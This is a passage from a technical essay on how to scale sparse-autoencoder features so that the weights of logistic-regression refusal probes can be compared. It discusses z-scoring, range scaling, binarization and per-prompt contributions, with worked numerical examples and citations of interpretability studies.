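The standard recipe for SAE probes also uses the difference in mean activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran prompts through Gemma-2-9B, took the SAE activations at the last token, and ranked the features by the absolute difference between their means on the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the top 16 or 128 features. When the features are unscaled, both the ranking and the L1 penalty favour those with large activations.

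Suppose an explosives feature fires on 4% of refusals and no answers, with strength 5, and a formatting feature fires on 60% of refusals and 50% of answers, with strength 3. Their mean differences between refusals and answers are 0.2 and 0.3, so the formatting feature ranks higher. In a balanced sample, their standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.49. Dividing each mean difference by the feature's standard deviation gives 0.29 and 0.20, which reverses the order. If only one of the two makes the top 16, which one it is depends on the scale used, and standardising the 16 selected features afterwards can't restore the excluded one.

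Kantamneni and colleagues describe no scaling step between selecting features and fitting the probe. The documentation of *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package based on their code, lists settings for the penalty and the number of features but none for scaling. Written descriptions sometimes leave out preprocessing, so it is safer to check the code that produced a probe's weights before interpreting them. Defaults also differ between packages. As Larsson and Wallin note, glmnet, a popular lasso package, standardises features by default, whereas scikit-learn's documentation recommends leaving sparse 0/1 features unscaled.

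Kantamneni and colleagues compared the accuracy of SAE probes and ordinary probes, and their main result is unfavourable to SAE probes. For each of 113 classification tasks, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. SAE probes were picked on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They didn't help with little training data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples or shifted test data either. In a direct comparison, SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes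 at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

Poor scaling probably explains little of this. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths per probe, spanning ten orders of magnitude, and the weakest would hardly shrink the coefficients. Replacing each activation with on or off, which removes differences in strength, didn't help significantly either. The ranking by mean difference may still have discarded useful rare features, but using more features would lessen that problem, and the probes with 128 features still lost. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two first authors, writing as Subhash and Josh, still consider interpretation the best current case for SAEs, because named features made it considerably easier to find flaws in datasets. For that use, the sizes of the weights matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

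Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a similar method, but their SAE probes did better than probes on the raw activation vectors. They trained the probes on GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews, using an SAE with about 512,000 features. They took each feature's maximum over the prompt, kept around 1,000 features by mean difference and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They don't mention scaling in their description of the method either. Their comparison didn't include the stronger multi-token baseline that lowered the SAE probes' win rate in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which may explain some of the disagreement.

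Tillman and Mossing compared L1 and L2 penalties and saw no difference in performance. The weights could still differ a great deal, because L1 sets many of them to exactly zero, while L2 spreads weight over features that tend to fire together. A list of the top features could therefore change completely while the accuracy stays the same.

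## Dividing by the standard deviation: per-feature z-scoring

Z-scoring measures each feature in units of its own standard deviation. You compute a feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ over a reference set, usually the training prompts, and replace every activation z with

(z − μ) / σ

You then train the probe on the z-scored values. Each feature's weight u is a standardised coefficient, which is the change in the log-odds of refusal when the feature rises by one standard deviation σ and the other features stay the same. On raw activations, the same probe has the weight w = u/σ, so u = w·σ, which doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of the activations.

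Z-scoring also changes the meaning of the constant b, which becomes the log-odds for a prompt on which every feature is at its mean. No real prompt looks like this, because most features are zero on most prompts, while their means are slightly above zero.

The size of the standardised coefficient u also measures how much a feature's contribution to the log-odds typically varies from prompt to prompt. The feature adds w·z to the log-odds, and this amount has a standard deviation of |w|·σ over the reference set. A feature with a huge weight but the same activation on every prompt would score zero, because it adds the same amount to every prompt's log-odds.

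### One standard deviation of a sparse feature

Two adults can easily differ in height by one standard deviation. Sparse features don't vary like this. Take a feature that is either silent or fires with strength m. Its mean is p·m and its standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)), so after z-scoring it takes only two values:

silent: −√(p/(1 − p))  firing: √((1 − p)/p)

The distance between the two values is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the firing frequency p because the strength m cancels. The last column of the table gives the change in log-odds when the feature goes from silent to firing, for a standardised coefficient of 0.1.

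| p | Value when silent | Value when firing | Change in log-odds, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | −0.33 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1% | −0.10 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | −0.03 | 31.6 | 3.2 |

None of these features ever changes by one standard deviation. The feature in the last row either moves by about 32 standard deviations or doesn't move at all. Its coefficient is only 0.1, but a single firing multiplies the odds of refusal by about 24.

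Most SAE features vary in strength, which reduces this effect slightly. The explosives feature from the earlier example fires on 0.1% of prompts with m = 10 and s = 5, so its standard deviation is 0.35. Two prompts that both activate it could easily differ by that much, but the difference would be trivial, and the increase from zero to a typical activation is still 28 standard deviations. For the politeness feature, with p = 40%, m = 2 and s = 1, the same increase is 1.7 standard deviations.

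Suppose a typical firing of either feature adds 2 to the log-odds. The raw weights are then 0.2 for explosives and 1 for politeness, and the standardised coefficients are 0.07 and 1.17. The standardised coefficient for politeness is more than 16 times as large, even though a typical firing of either feature changes the log-odds by the same amount. This difference comes entirely from how often the features fire and how much their firings vary.

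Rare features also have unreliable standard deviations. In a training set of 1,000 prompts, you would expect the explosives feature to fire once, and there is a 37% chance that it doesn't fire at all. If it doesn't, σ is zero and the z-score is undefined, even for later prompts where the feature fires. If the feature fires once with strength 10, σ is 0.32, and a second firing of the same strength raises it to 0.45. One extra firing can therefore raise the standardised coefficient by about 40% for the same raw weight.

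### Scaling without centring

Dividing by σ without subtracting μ keeps the zeros in the data, which can save a lot of storage. A table of 10,000 prompts and 131,072 features has 1.3 billion entries and takes about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. If only 1% of the entries are nonzero, storing just those entries and their positions takes about 0.1 gigabytes.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) divide each SAE feature by its root mean square, the square root of the average of z², without centring it. Their detector of AI-written text uses features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, taking each feature's maximum over the document. They use z-scores only for a baseline with dense inputs. The root mean square equals √(p(m² + s²)), which is the approximation to σ given earlier for rare features. It matches σ to three decimal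 places for the explosives feature, but for politeness it is 1.41 and σ is 1.17. The choice between them matters a great deal for dense features. For example, a feature that fires on every prompt with m = 10 and s = 1 has a root mean square of 10.05 and a σ of 1.

After training, Dugan and colleagues fold the scale back into the weights so that the classifier can run on unscaled activations. The final weights are therefore raw coefficients again, and anyone who wants to compare them has to multiply each one by its feature's scale first.

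### How researchers use z-scored features

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, look for features of a text that might change how people respond to it, such as what makes a comment at a Californian city council meeting seem civil. They start from labelled texts and published SAEs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They drop SAE features whose descriptions mention things like punctuation or code, features that fire on more than 1% of the training data (presumably the SAE's) or more than 70% of their own corpus, and features with zero variance. They then z-score the rest "to ensure features are comparable" and keep the k features whose means differ most between the two classes, trying values of k from 16 to 256. They fit a logistic regression on these with an L1 penalty, whose strength they choose by cross-validation, and rank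 the features by the absolute value of their coefficients.

Because z-scoring comes first in this recipe, it also affects which features reach the probe. For a z-scored feature, the difference between the class means is its correlation with the label multiplied by a constant that is the same for every feature (2 in a balanced dataset), so the selection step ranks features by correlation. Suppose one on/off feature fires on 2% of refusals and no answers, and another fires on 55% of refusals and 45% of answers. Their z-scored differences are both about 0.20. The first feature fires only on refusals and the second predicts them barely better than chance, yet they rank about equally because the second fires on many more prompts. So z-scoring reduces the advantage of common features, as in the earlier example of explosives and formatting, but doesn't remove it.

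Feldman and colleagues note that L1 coefficients are biased and depend on how many features are in the model, so they also take each feature's median rank across the different regression fits. A feature that comes third in most fits and fortieth in one keeps a high rank. This guards against instability in the fitting, but it can't correct for the spread of the features, because a feature with a large σ in this corpus has the same large σ in every fit. They then read the descriptions of the high-ranking features and choose by hand the ones that fit their research question. The method seems reasonable for drawing up a shortlist like this, since a feature that should be third and comes eighth will still be considered.

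*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) uses a variant that doesn't involve a probe on the SAE features. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and looked for SAE features that respond to one class more than the others. He first replaced each activation z with log(1 + z), which keeps zero at zero and turns activations of 1, 10 and 100 into 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, so a few very strong firings no longer dominate the average. The transform has to come before any centring, because log(1 + z) is undefined for values of −1 or less. Its effect also depends on the unit of z. The curve is almost straight for activations well below 1 and flattens out well above 1, so expressing the same feature in units ten times smaller changes the shape of its curve in a way that dividing by a standard deviation afterwards can't undo.

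Lee then averaged the logs within each class and standardised each feature's four class averages against one another. On this scale, a feature that fires in only one class gets the highest possible score, whether it fires on every prompt in that class or on just one. A minimum firing rate is therefore essential. Lee required features to fire on at least 5% of the prompts in the target class, but this is a weak filter with so few prompts. A single firing was enough for the 17 coherent statements and for the 12 underdetermined ones. One of the features he selected for paradox fired on three paradox prompts (9%) and on no other prompts. He presents these features only as candidates. He also found that several of the candidates that fired on nearly every prompt were strongly correlated with the length of the activation vector, so standardising a feature doesn't remove the effect of vector length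 described earlier.

### The objection from statistics

The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* lists critics of standardised coefficients going back to 1961. The central complaint is that these coefficients mix the relationship between two variables with the amount of variation in the sample. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, objected to using them as measures of effect in epidemiology.

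King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, uses a small numerical example to show that a standardised coefficient can change while the slope stays the same. Three observations with x = 2, 4, 4 and y = 5, 5, 6 give a fitted slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation, x = 20 and y = 9.5, which lies exactly on the line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of x rises from 1.16 to 8.39 and the standardised coefficient almost doubles. King also standardises y, and the increased variation in y offsets much of the change. A refusal probe's standardised coefficient has no such offset, because log-odds keep their own unit. If 0.25 were a probe weight, w·σ would rise from 0.29 to 2.10, about sevenfold.

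The same thing happens when a feature fires more often in one dataset than in another. If a feature has w = 0.4, m = 10 and s = 4, a typical firing adds 4 to the log-odds, whatever else is in the dataset.

| Firing frequency | σ | w·σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 3.26 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 5.08 | 2.03 |
| 58% | 5.80 | 2.32 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.60 |

As the share of inputs on which the feature is on rises from 1% to 30%, the standardised coefficient grows almost fivefold, even though the probe stays the same. The coefficient peaks at 58% and then falls, because a feature that is nearly always on varies less than one that is on about half the time.

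Changing the mix of harmful and ordinary prompts can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose this feature responds to explosives and, as in an earlier example, fires on 30% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A politeness feature fires on 40% of both kinds, with m = 2, s = 1 and a weight of −0.8. In a training set that is half harmful, the standardised coefficients are 1.56 for explosives and −0.93 for politeness, so explosives ranks first. In traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, they are 0.27 and −0.93, so politeness ranks first. Two teams that standardise the same probe's weights on these two sets of prompts could disagree about which feature matters more, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

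In *When correlations go bad*, Baguley describes how the choice of sample can have this effect in psychology. In a simulation with 500 participants, two variables had a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation was only 0.19 among the 100 participants in the middle of the range on the first variable. Selecting people from the two extremes instead inflates the correlation. In simple cases like this one, neither kind of selection biases the unstandardised slope.

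Many probe datasets contain only extreme cases. Yeo and colleagues, for instance, trained their probe on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. Such a dataset leaves out ambiguous requests, on which an explosives feature might fire weakly or only occasionally. The feature's standard deviation, and therefore its standardised coefficient, will probably be larger on this dataset than on ordinary traffic. Selecting features by their correlation with the label has the same weakness.

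King also doubts that standardising makes coefficients comparable. In his invented example, each apple eaten per week reduces visits to the doctor by 1.5 a year, and each orange by 0.25. Apples therefore have the larger effect per piece of fruit. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges 5 cents, oranges have the larger effect per dollar, reducing visits by five compared with three for apples. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit. If the model also includes people's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10, there is no common unit, and he argues that dividing by standard deviations doesn't create one.

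SAE features are easier to compare than fruit or opinions because unit-length decoder vectors give all activations a common unit of length. By King's standard, you could compare raw weights per unit of length. But his fruit example also shows why you may want a different comparison. Effect per unit of length, effect per firing and effect per standard deviation measure different things about the probe, and they can rank the same two features differently.

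### When the spread belongs in the answer

The objection is strongest when someone treats a standardised coefficient as a property of the probe or of the language model. It is much weaker when the aim is to describe what the probe does on one set of prompts. Suppose the operator of a chat model wants to know why the probe's log-odds varied across last month's prompts. If almost nobody asked about explosives, the explosives feature explains little of that variation and should rank low.

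Standardised coefficients answer this question quite directly. If the features are uncorrelated, the variance of the log-odds is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients. In the example with two features, explosives accounts for 74% of the variance on the half-harmful training set and 8% on the ordinary traffic. Both figures are correct descriptions of the same probe. What the operator needs is a σ computed on last month's prompts, and the training set's σ would give a misleading answer. (When features are correlated, the variance also contains terms for pairs of features, and no single split between them is correct.)

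A safety team may instead want to know what the probe does when somebody asks about explosives. The answer doesn't depend on how rare such requests are, but σ does, so multiplying the weight by σ obscures it. Rare, dangerous requests are often the reason for building the probe, so ranking features by standardised coefficients could put the ones the team cares about at the bottom of the list.

The raw weight is safer than the standardised coefficient for comparing probes trained on different datasets, provided that the probes use the same SAE, pooling rule and features. If a feature's standardised coefficient doubles from one refusal probe to another, the second probe may have learned a larger raw weight, or the feature may vary more in the second dataset. Reporting the raw weight and σ separately shows which changed.

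### Dividing by two standard deviations

Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, accepts that standardising can't settle questions of cause or make fits to different datasets comparable. He still wants a default, because people will read coefficients off a table anyway, and the usual alternative is whatever units the data file uses. He proposes centring each numeric input and dividing it by two standard deviations, and centring yes-or-no inputs without rescaling them.

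The factor of two comes from the yes-or-no inputs. An input that is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations. Dividing a numeric input by 2σ makes its coefficient describe a change of two standard deviations as well, roughly from a low value to a high one. Gelman illustrates this with a logistic regression that predicts whether a New York apartment has rodents. In the original units, the coefficient is 0.49 for the number of physical defects in the apartment and 0.51 for Hispanic residents. After rescaling, the coefficient for defects rises to 1.47, because apartments commonly differ by several defects, while the coefficient for Hispanic residents stays at 0.51.

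In a probe whose inputs are all SAE features, dividing every feature by 2σ instead of σ doubles every coefficient and leaves their ranking unchanged. Dividing by 2σ can change the ranking only when some inputs stay unscaled, such as an input for whether the conversation includes a system prompt, or features converted to on/off variables.

The proposal works poorly for rare features. Gelman notes that for an input with a 90/10 split, two standard deviations are only 0.6, so an unscaled input is no longer comparable to the numeric ones. For an on/off feature that fires on 1% of prompts, two standard deviations are 0.2, and at 0.1% they are 0.06. If you leave such a feature unscaled, its coefficient describes a change of 10 or 32 standard deviations, while the coefficients of the numeric inputs describe a change of two. If you scale it, its coefficient describes a fraction of a firing. Gelman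 suggests that the smaller change may be a reasonable comparison for rare groups, since the full change from 0 to 1 could overstate how much the input matters in the regression. This is the same argument for including the spread as before, and it applies for the same purposes.

His reading of the scale as a comparison between the mean minus one standard deviation and the mean plus one also fails for features that fire less than half the time. For an on/off feature with p = 50%, these two points are exactly its off and on values. At any lower frequency, the lower point is negative, which is impossible for an SAE activation. The explosives feature has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the comparison runs from −0.34 to 0.36, and even the upper point is far below a typical firing of 10.

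The choice matters even more when the probe is trained on the scaled features. *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) scales all inputs except yes-or-no ones to a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the same as dividing by 2σ. It then gives every coefficient a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values before seeing the data, which acts much like a penalty. The default prior is a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5, which puts half of its probability between −2.5 and 2.5. On the explosives feature, a coefficient of 2.5 per two standard deviations means that a typical firing raises the log-odds of refusal by 35, which makes refusal practically certain. So a prior that mildly discourages large effects in most regressions barely discourages them for a rare SAE feature scaled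 this way. If you instead turn the feature into an on/off variable and leave it unscaled, the same prior puts half of its probability on log-odds changes of 2.5 or less per firing.

Gelman recommends printing scaled coefficients alongside the originals. For an SAE probe, it would also help to print p, m and s for each feature. A reader who knows how often a feature fires on another set of prompts can then put that frequency into the earlier variance formula and calculate the standardised coefficient for that set without retraining the probe, as long as the feature fires with similar strength in both sets.

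## Dividing by the maximum: range scaling and binarization

Range scaling divides each of a feature's activations z by M, the feature's largest activation over a reference set. SAE activations are never negative, so the scaled values in that set run from 0 (inactive) to 1 (the maximum). If a probe trained on the scaled values gives the feature a weight u, the equivalent weight on raw activations is w = u/M. The max-normalised coefficient is therefore w·M, the change in the log-odds of refusal when the feature goes from inactive to its maximum and the other features stay the same.

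You can also train the probe on standardised features, convert the weights back to raw units and multiply them by M. This is often better when the probe is trained with a penalty, because dividing by the maximum before training doesn't offset the extra shrinkage of rare on/off features.

### What the maximum measures

Range scaling leaves zeros at zero, so a large table of activations still takes little memory to store. The scaled values also don't depend on how often the feature fires, as long as M is fixed. Take the explosives and politeness features from the earlier example, with raw weights of 0.2 and 1, so that a typical firing of either adds 2 to the log-odds. Suppose each feature's maximum is three times its typical activation, so the maxima are 30 and 6. Both max-normalised coefficients are then 6, whereas the standardised ones were 0.07 and 1.17. If requests about explosives became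 ten times as common, the explosives feature's standardised coefficient would roughly triple, but its max-normalised coefficient would still be 6.

Range scaling suits a safety team that cares about rare, dangerous requests. For a feature with a positive weight, w·M is the most it can add to the log-odds on any prompt in the reference set. If b is −4 and no other feature fires, a feature with w·M = 6 can raise the probability of refusal above 50%, but one with w·M = 3 can't. For a feature with a negative weight, w·M shows how far it can lower the log-odds, which helps when looking for attacks like the one Bricken and colleagues built from a formatting feature.

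w·M can be misleading on ordinary prompts. A feature that always fires with strength 10 and has a weight of 0.2 gets a coefficient of 2, compared with 6 for the explosives feature, although both typically add the same amount to the log-odds when they fire. Squared max-normalised coefficients also don't add up to the variance of the log-odds, whereas squared standardised coefficients do when features are uncorrelated.

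### One example sets the scale

The largest activation comes from a single example. Larsson and Wallin warn that scaling by the maximum is sensitive to outliers, and that the extremes of a sample often depend on its size. If a larger corpus raises the explosives feature's maximum from 30 to 60, its scaled coefficient doubles from 6 to 12. The feature then looks twice as important as politeness, even though the probe's weights and predictions haven't changed.

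How fast M grows with more data depends on the upper tail of the activations. If strengths are exponentially distributed with mean m, ten times as many firings add about 2.3m to the expected maximum. If the tail is heavier, so that doubling an activation makes it eight times rarer, eight times as much data roughly doubles M, however much data you already have. A larger corpus therefore inflates some coefficients more than others and can change their ranking.

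A maximum computed from data also depends on the number of firings, and so partly on firing frequency. The table shows the expected M for two features whose strengths are exponentially distributed with the same mean m.

| Prompts in the reference set | M if the feature fires on 0.1% | M if the feature fires on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0m | 6.6m |
| 10,000 | 2.9m | 8.9m |
| 100,000 | 5.2m | 11.2m |

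When the two features have equal raw weights, the common feature's coefficient is 6.6 times as large as the rare one's in the smallest set and about twice as large in the largest. As with z-scoring, a feature that never fires in the reference set can't be scaled.

The strongest activation may also come from a token with an unusually long activation vector, as it probably does for many of the features that Naihin and Stambler examined. An odd maximum is easy to check by reading the one prompt that produced M.

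### The probe's data or a public corpus

Public feature dashboards, such as Neuronpedia, show the texts on which each feature of a published SAE fires most strongly. The largest activation shown is a convenient M, with the advantage that everyone who uses the same dashboard divides by the same number. If two refusal probes share an SAE and a pooling rule, a feature's scaled coefficient then doubles from one probe to the other only if its raw weight doubles.

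However, the dashboard's corpus is usually much larger and more general than the probe's training data, and its maximum may be far higher. Suppose a last-token probe gives a feature a weight of 0.5, and the feature never exceeds 4 on the training prompts but reaches 60 somewhere in the dashboard's corpus. The scaled coefficient is 2 with the training maximum and 30 with the dashboard maximum. An increase of 30 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of refusal by about ten trillion, an effect that nothing in the training data supports. The coefficient of 2 reflects the feature's range on the prompts used to train the probe.

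Pooling can make the mismatch worse. Dashboards record activations on single tokens, whereas the probe's input is one number per prompt. The two are on the same scale if the probe uses the maximum over the prompt, but not if it uses the mean. The earlier feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens with activation 5 has a typical mean-pooled value of 0.016 on 500-token prompts that activate it. A dashboard maximum of 5 would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about 300. Under sum pooling, the total for a prompt can exceed the dashboard's maximum. Computing M from pooled values is safer for any pooling rule except the maximum.

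### Percentiles of the firings

A high percentile is more stable than the maximum. You take only the examples on which the feature fires, find the activation that, say, 95% of them don't exceed, and multiply w by it. Adding prompts on which the feature is silent doesn't change this number, so it still doesn't depend on how often the feature fires. If activation strengths are exponentially distributed, the 95th percentile is 3.0m in a corpus of any size, apart from sampling error. That error is about 15% of the percentile's value with 100 firings and 1.5% with 10,000. The corresponding errors for the maximum are about 25% and 13%, and the maximum also tends to rise as the corpus grows.

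Leaving out the zeros is essential because, over all prompts, even the 99th percentile is zero for a feature that fires on fewer than 1% of them. The same problem rules out a common remedy for outliers, which Larsson and Wallin list as robust normalisation. It subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the first and third quartiles. That distance is zero for any feature that fires on less than a quarter of prompts, because both quartiles are zero.

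Using a percentile instead of the maximum doesn't help much with very rare features. If a feature fires five times, the 95th percentile of those activations is close to the maximum. A report could list the number of firings next to each coefficient to show which ones are based on only a few examples. Activations above the percentile scale to values above 1, which is harmless. Clipping them to 1 before training would change the probe's inputs, and its weights would no longer convert back to raw coefficients.

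### Relevant ranges

You can also choose the range yourself. Grace, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying relative importance*, propose this for ecological models of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a species is present. They call the chosen interval a "relevant range" and use it in place of the standard deviation. To support this, their conference abstract from the same year, *Coefficient standardization in regression and structural models with binary outcomes*, reports that the standard deviation of a yes-or-no predictor is roughly 0.5 of its range. For a normally distributed predictor, it is between 0.20 and 0.15 of the range, depending on the sample size, and for skewed ones it can fall to 0.05. A change of one standard deviation can therefore cover half of one predictor's range and a twentieth of another's.

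The disparity can be even larger for SAE features. With maxima of 30 for explosives and 6 for politeness, the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.19 of the range, a 16-fold difference. But this doesn't show that the range is the better scale for every purpose. For normal predictors, the ratio of standard deviation to range depends on sample size, because the range grows as larger samples include more extreme values while the standard deviation stays about the same.

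A relevant range avoids the instability because the analyst sets it. *Coefficients*, a chapter of an online guide to structural equation modelling, says this range is usually the full range of the data but can be narrower. For models fitted to different datasets, the chapter suggests a range that stays within the values observed in every dataset. If the explosives feature reaches 30 in one team's prompts and 60 in another's, both teams can report the effect of going from 0 to 30, so their scaled coefficients differ only if their raw weights do.

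For a refusal probe, a good upper limit might be the feature's average activation on explicit requests for bomb-making instructions. If that average is 15 and the coefficient w is 0.2, the reported effect is 3, and a reader knows what kind of prompt it refers to. Choosing such a limit takes judgement, which is feasible for ten features but not for ten thousand. For a long list, it is more practical to use a percentile by default and choose limits by hand only for the few features that someone will discuss in detail.

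Grace and colleagues also divide by the spread of the outcome. One way to estimate this spread in logistic regression, described in the chapter, is to add π²/3 to the variance of the predicted log-odds and take the square root. If the predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, the divisor is about 3.5. This divisor is the same for every feature in a probe, so it doesn't affect the ranking within that probe and matters only when comparing coefficients between probes.

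### Binarization

Binarization replaces each activation with 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. Every feature that fires at all then has a maximum of 1, so the raw and max-normalised coefficients are the same. Each weight is the change in log-odds when the feature switches on.

The drawback of binarization is that a barely active feature counts as much as one at full strength. The weight averages over the weak and strong firings in the training data, so it can still differ between datasets. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.2 per unit of activation. The binarized feature's weight will be about 2 if firings average 10 in the training set, but about 0.6 if they average 3. With raw activations, the weight would be 0.2 in both cases.

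*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, tests binarization on tasks close to refusal, including detecting unsafe instructions, jailbreak attempts and toxic text. They used published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models and summed each feature's activations over all tokens in a text. They set the feature to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, then trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty and evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the unbinarized sums, on the model's activation vector at the last token, and on word counts weighted by how distinctive each word is.

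With all features included, the binarized version outperformed both the activation-vector and word-count baselines. It also matched the best results from keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest activations on each token, without having to select them. When the researchers kept only those activations, binarization could reduce performance, and the unbinarized version sometimes performed slightly better overall. They made the binarized version their default because it is simpler and loses little or no accuracy.

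This is decent evidence that a classifier can do without most of the information about strength, but weaker evidence that on/off inputs are better than graded ones. The paper mentions no scaling of the raw sums, so the L2 penalty probably affected features with large sums very differently from those with small sums. Binarization removes that problem, but so would dividing each sum by its standard deviation. The advantage over ordinary probes also varies by task. On multilingual toxicity, in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE features had an F1 score of 0.794 and the activation vectors 0.792. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and balances missed and false detections.

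A common unit also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Gallifant and colleagues compared the top 20 features of toxicity classifiers trained on different languages. Two lists often shared roughly two to eight features (between 0.06 and 0.26 of the two lists combined). A classifier trained on English nevertheless reached an F1 of 0.888 on Russian.

### The threshold has a unit

The threshold of 1 makes the result depend on scale again. If a feature's summed activation never exceeds 0.8, the feature is off for every text, and the classifier can't use it. If the same activations were expressed in units ten times smaller, 0.8 would become 8 and the feature would switch on. The published version of the paper describes binarization as showing whether a feature was "triggered above zero", but the actual rule also marks a feature as off when it fires only weakly. Because the rule applies to sums,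 it also depends on text length. A feature that fires with strength 0.3 needs four firings to count as on, which is more likely in a long text.

Binarizing at a threshold of zero gives the same result whatever a feature's unit, because rescaling a feature doesn't change when it fires. This threshold suits the SAEs in this study particularly well because their activation function, JumpReLU, has a learned minimum activation for each feature and outputs zero below it. But after summing over a long text, a threshold of zero can leave too many features on. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens independently, it fires at least once in 99% of 500-token prompts, and an input that is almost always 1 is of little use to a probe. A threshold set separately for each feature, such as the median of its non-zero pooled values, also doesn't depend on the unit, and it switches the feature on for only about half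 of the prompts that activate it.

### Comparing firing rates on refusals and answers

On/off activations can also identify refusal features without a probe. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, record whether each feature's activation is above zero at the token just before the reply. A feature's score is its firing rate on harmful prompts that the model refused minus its firing rate on benign prompts that it answered. The score lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the activation's unit. For each of 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, they keep the ten features with the highest positive scores. A small core of features recurs across the sets, but many others appear in only one or a few, such as those linked to legal disclaimers or to terse replies that the request makes no sense.

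A firing-rate difference and a probe weight can rank the same on/off features in opposite orders. Suppose an explosives feature fires on 4% of refusals and 0.5% of answers, and a formatting feature fires on 60% of refusals and 50% of answers. Formatting has the larger difference in rates, at 0.10 compared with 0.035 for explosives. But an unpenalized logistic regression on a single feature gives that feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds ratio, which is 2.1 for explosives and 0.4 for formatting. The difference in rates favours features that fire on many refusals, while the weight favours features whose firing is strong evidence of refusal.

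The difference in rates seems the more sensible choice for finding features common to many refusals, especially with little data. Joad and colleagues use 32 prompts per class in some of their sets, where one firing changes a feature's rate by about three percentage points. A feature that fires on one refusal and no answers therefore scores only 0.03, but its unpenalised weight would be infinite.

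The score is computed for each feature separately, so two features that always fire together both get full credit, whereas a probe might divide the weight between them. The score also can't distinguish refusal from harmful content when the two coincide. Joad and colleagues exclude harmful prompts that the model answered and benign prompts that it refused, to avoid cases where the model behaved abnormally, but those prompts would also show whether a feature tracks the model's decision or the topic of the request.

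## Multiplying the weight by a typical activation

After z-scoring or range scaling, a coefficient gives the effect of a hypothetical change in a feature, either by one standard deviation or from zero to the maximum. You can instead multiply each weight by the feature's actual activations. On a given prompt, feature j contributes wⱼzⱼ to the log-odds of refusal, and the contributions of all the features add up to the log-odds minus the constant b.

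In the earlier two-feature probe, b was −4, the explosives feature contributed 3, and the caution feature contributed 2, which gave a 73% probability of refusal. Without the explosives feature, the log-odds would have been −2 (12%), and without the caution feature, −1 (27%). If the probe predicts refusal above 50%, removing either feature would have changed the prediction.

A contribution is measured in log-odds whatever the activation's unit, so rescaling a feature after training leaves its contribution unchanged. An inactive SAE feature contributes zero, so to explain the log-odds for one prompt, you only need to list the features that fire on it.

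### Which prompts to average over

Ranking features for a whole dataset requires averaging, and a "typical" contribution can be defined in several ways. The explosives and politeness features from the earlier example have weights of 0.2 and 1. Explosives fires on 0.1% of prompts with a mean strength of 10, and politeness fires on 40% with a mean strength of 2. Suppose the model refuses 2% of prompts. Explosives fires on 5% of the refused prompts and none of the answered ones, while politeness fires on 42% of the refused prompts and 40% of the answered ones. In the table, E[z] is the average activation over all prompts, and E[z | refused] is the average over refused prompts.

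| Average contribution | Formula | Explosives | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | w·E[z] = w·p·m | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Prompts where the feature fires | w·m | 2 | 2 |
| Refused prompts | w·E[z \| refused] | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Refused minus answered prompts | w·(E[z \| refused] − E[z \| answered]) | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Multiplying a feature's weight by its mean activation over all prompts gives its contribution to the probe's mean log-odds. This reduces the values of rare features more than z-scoring does, because a feature's mean activation falls faster with rarity than its standard deviation. The value for politeness is 400 times as large as the value for explosives on this measure, compared with about 16 times for the standardised coefficients.

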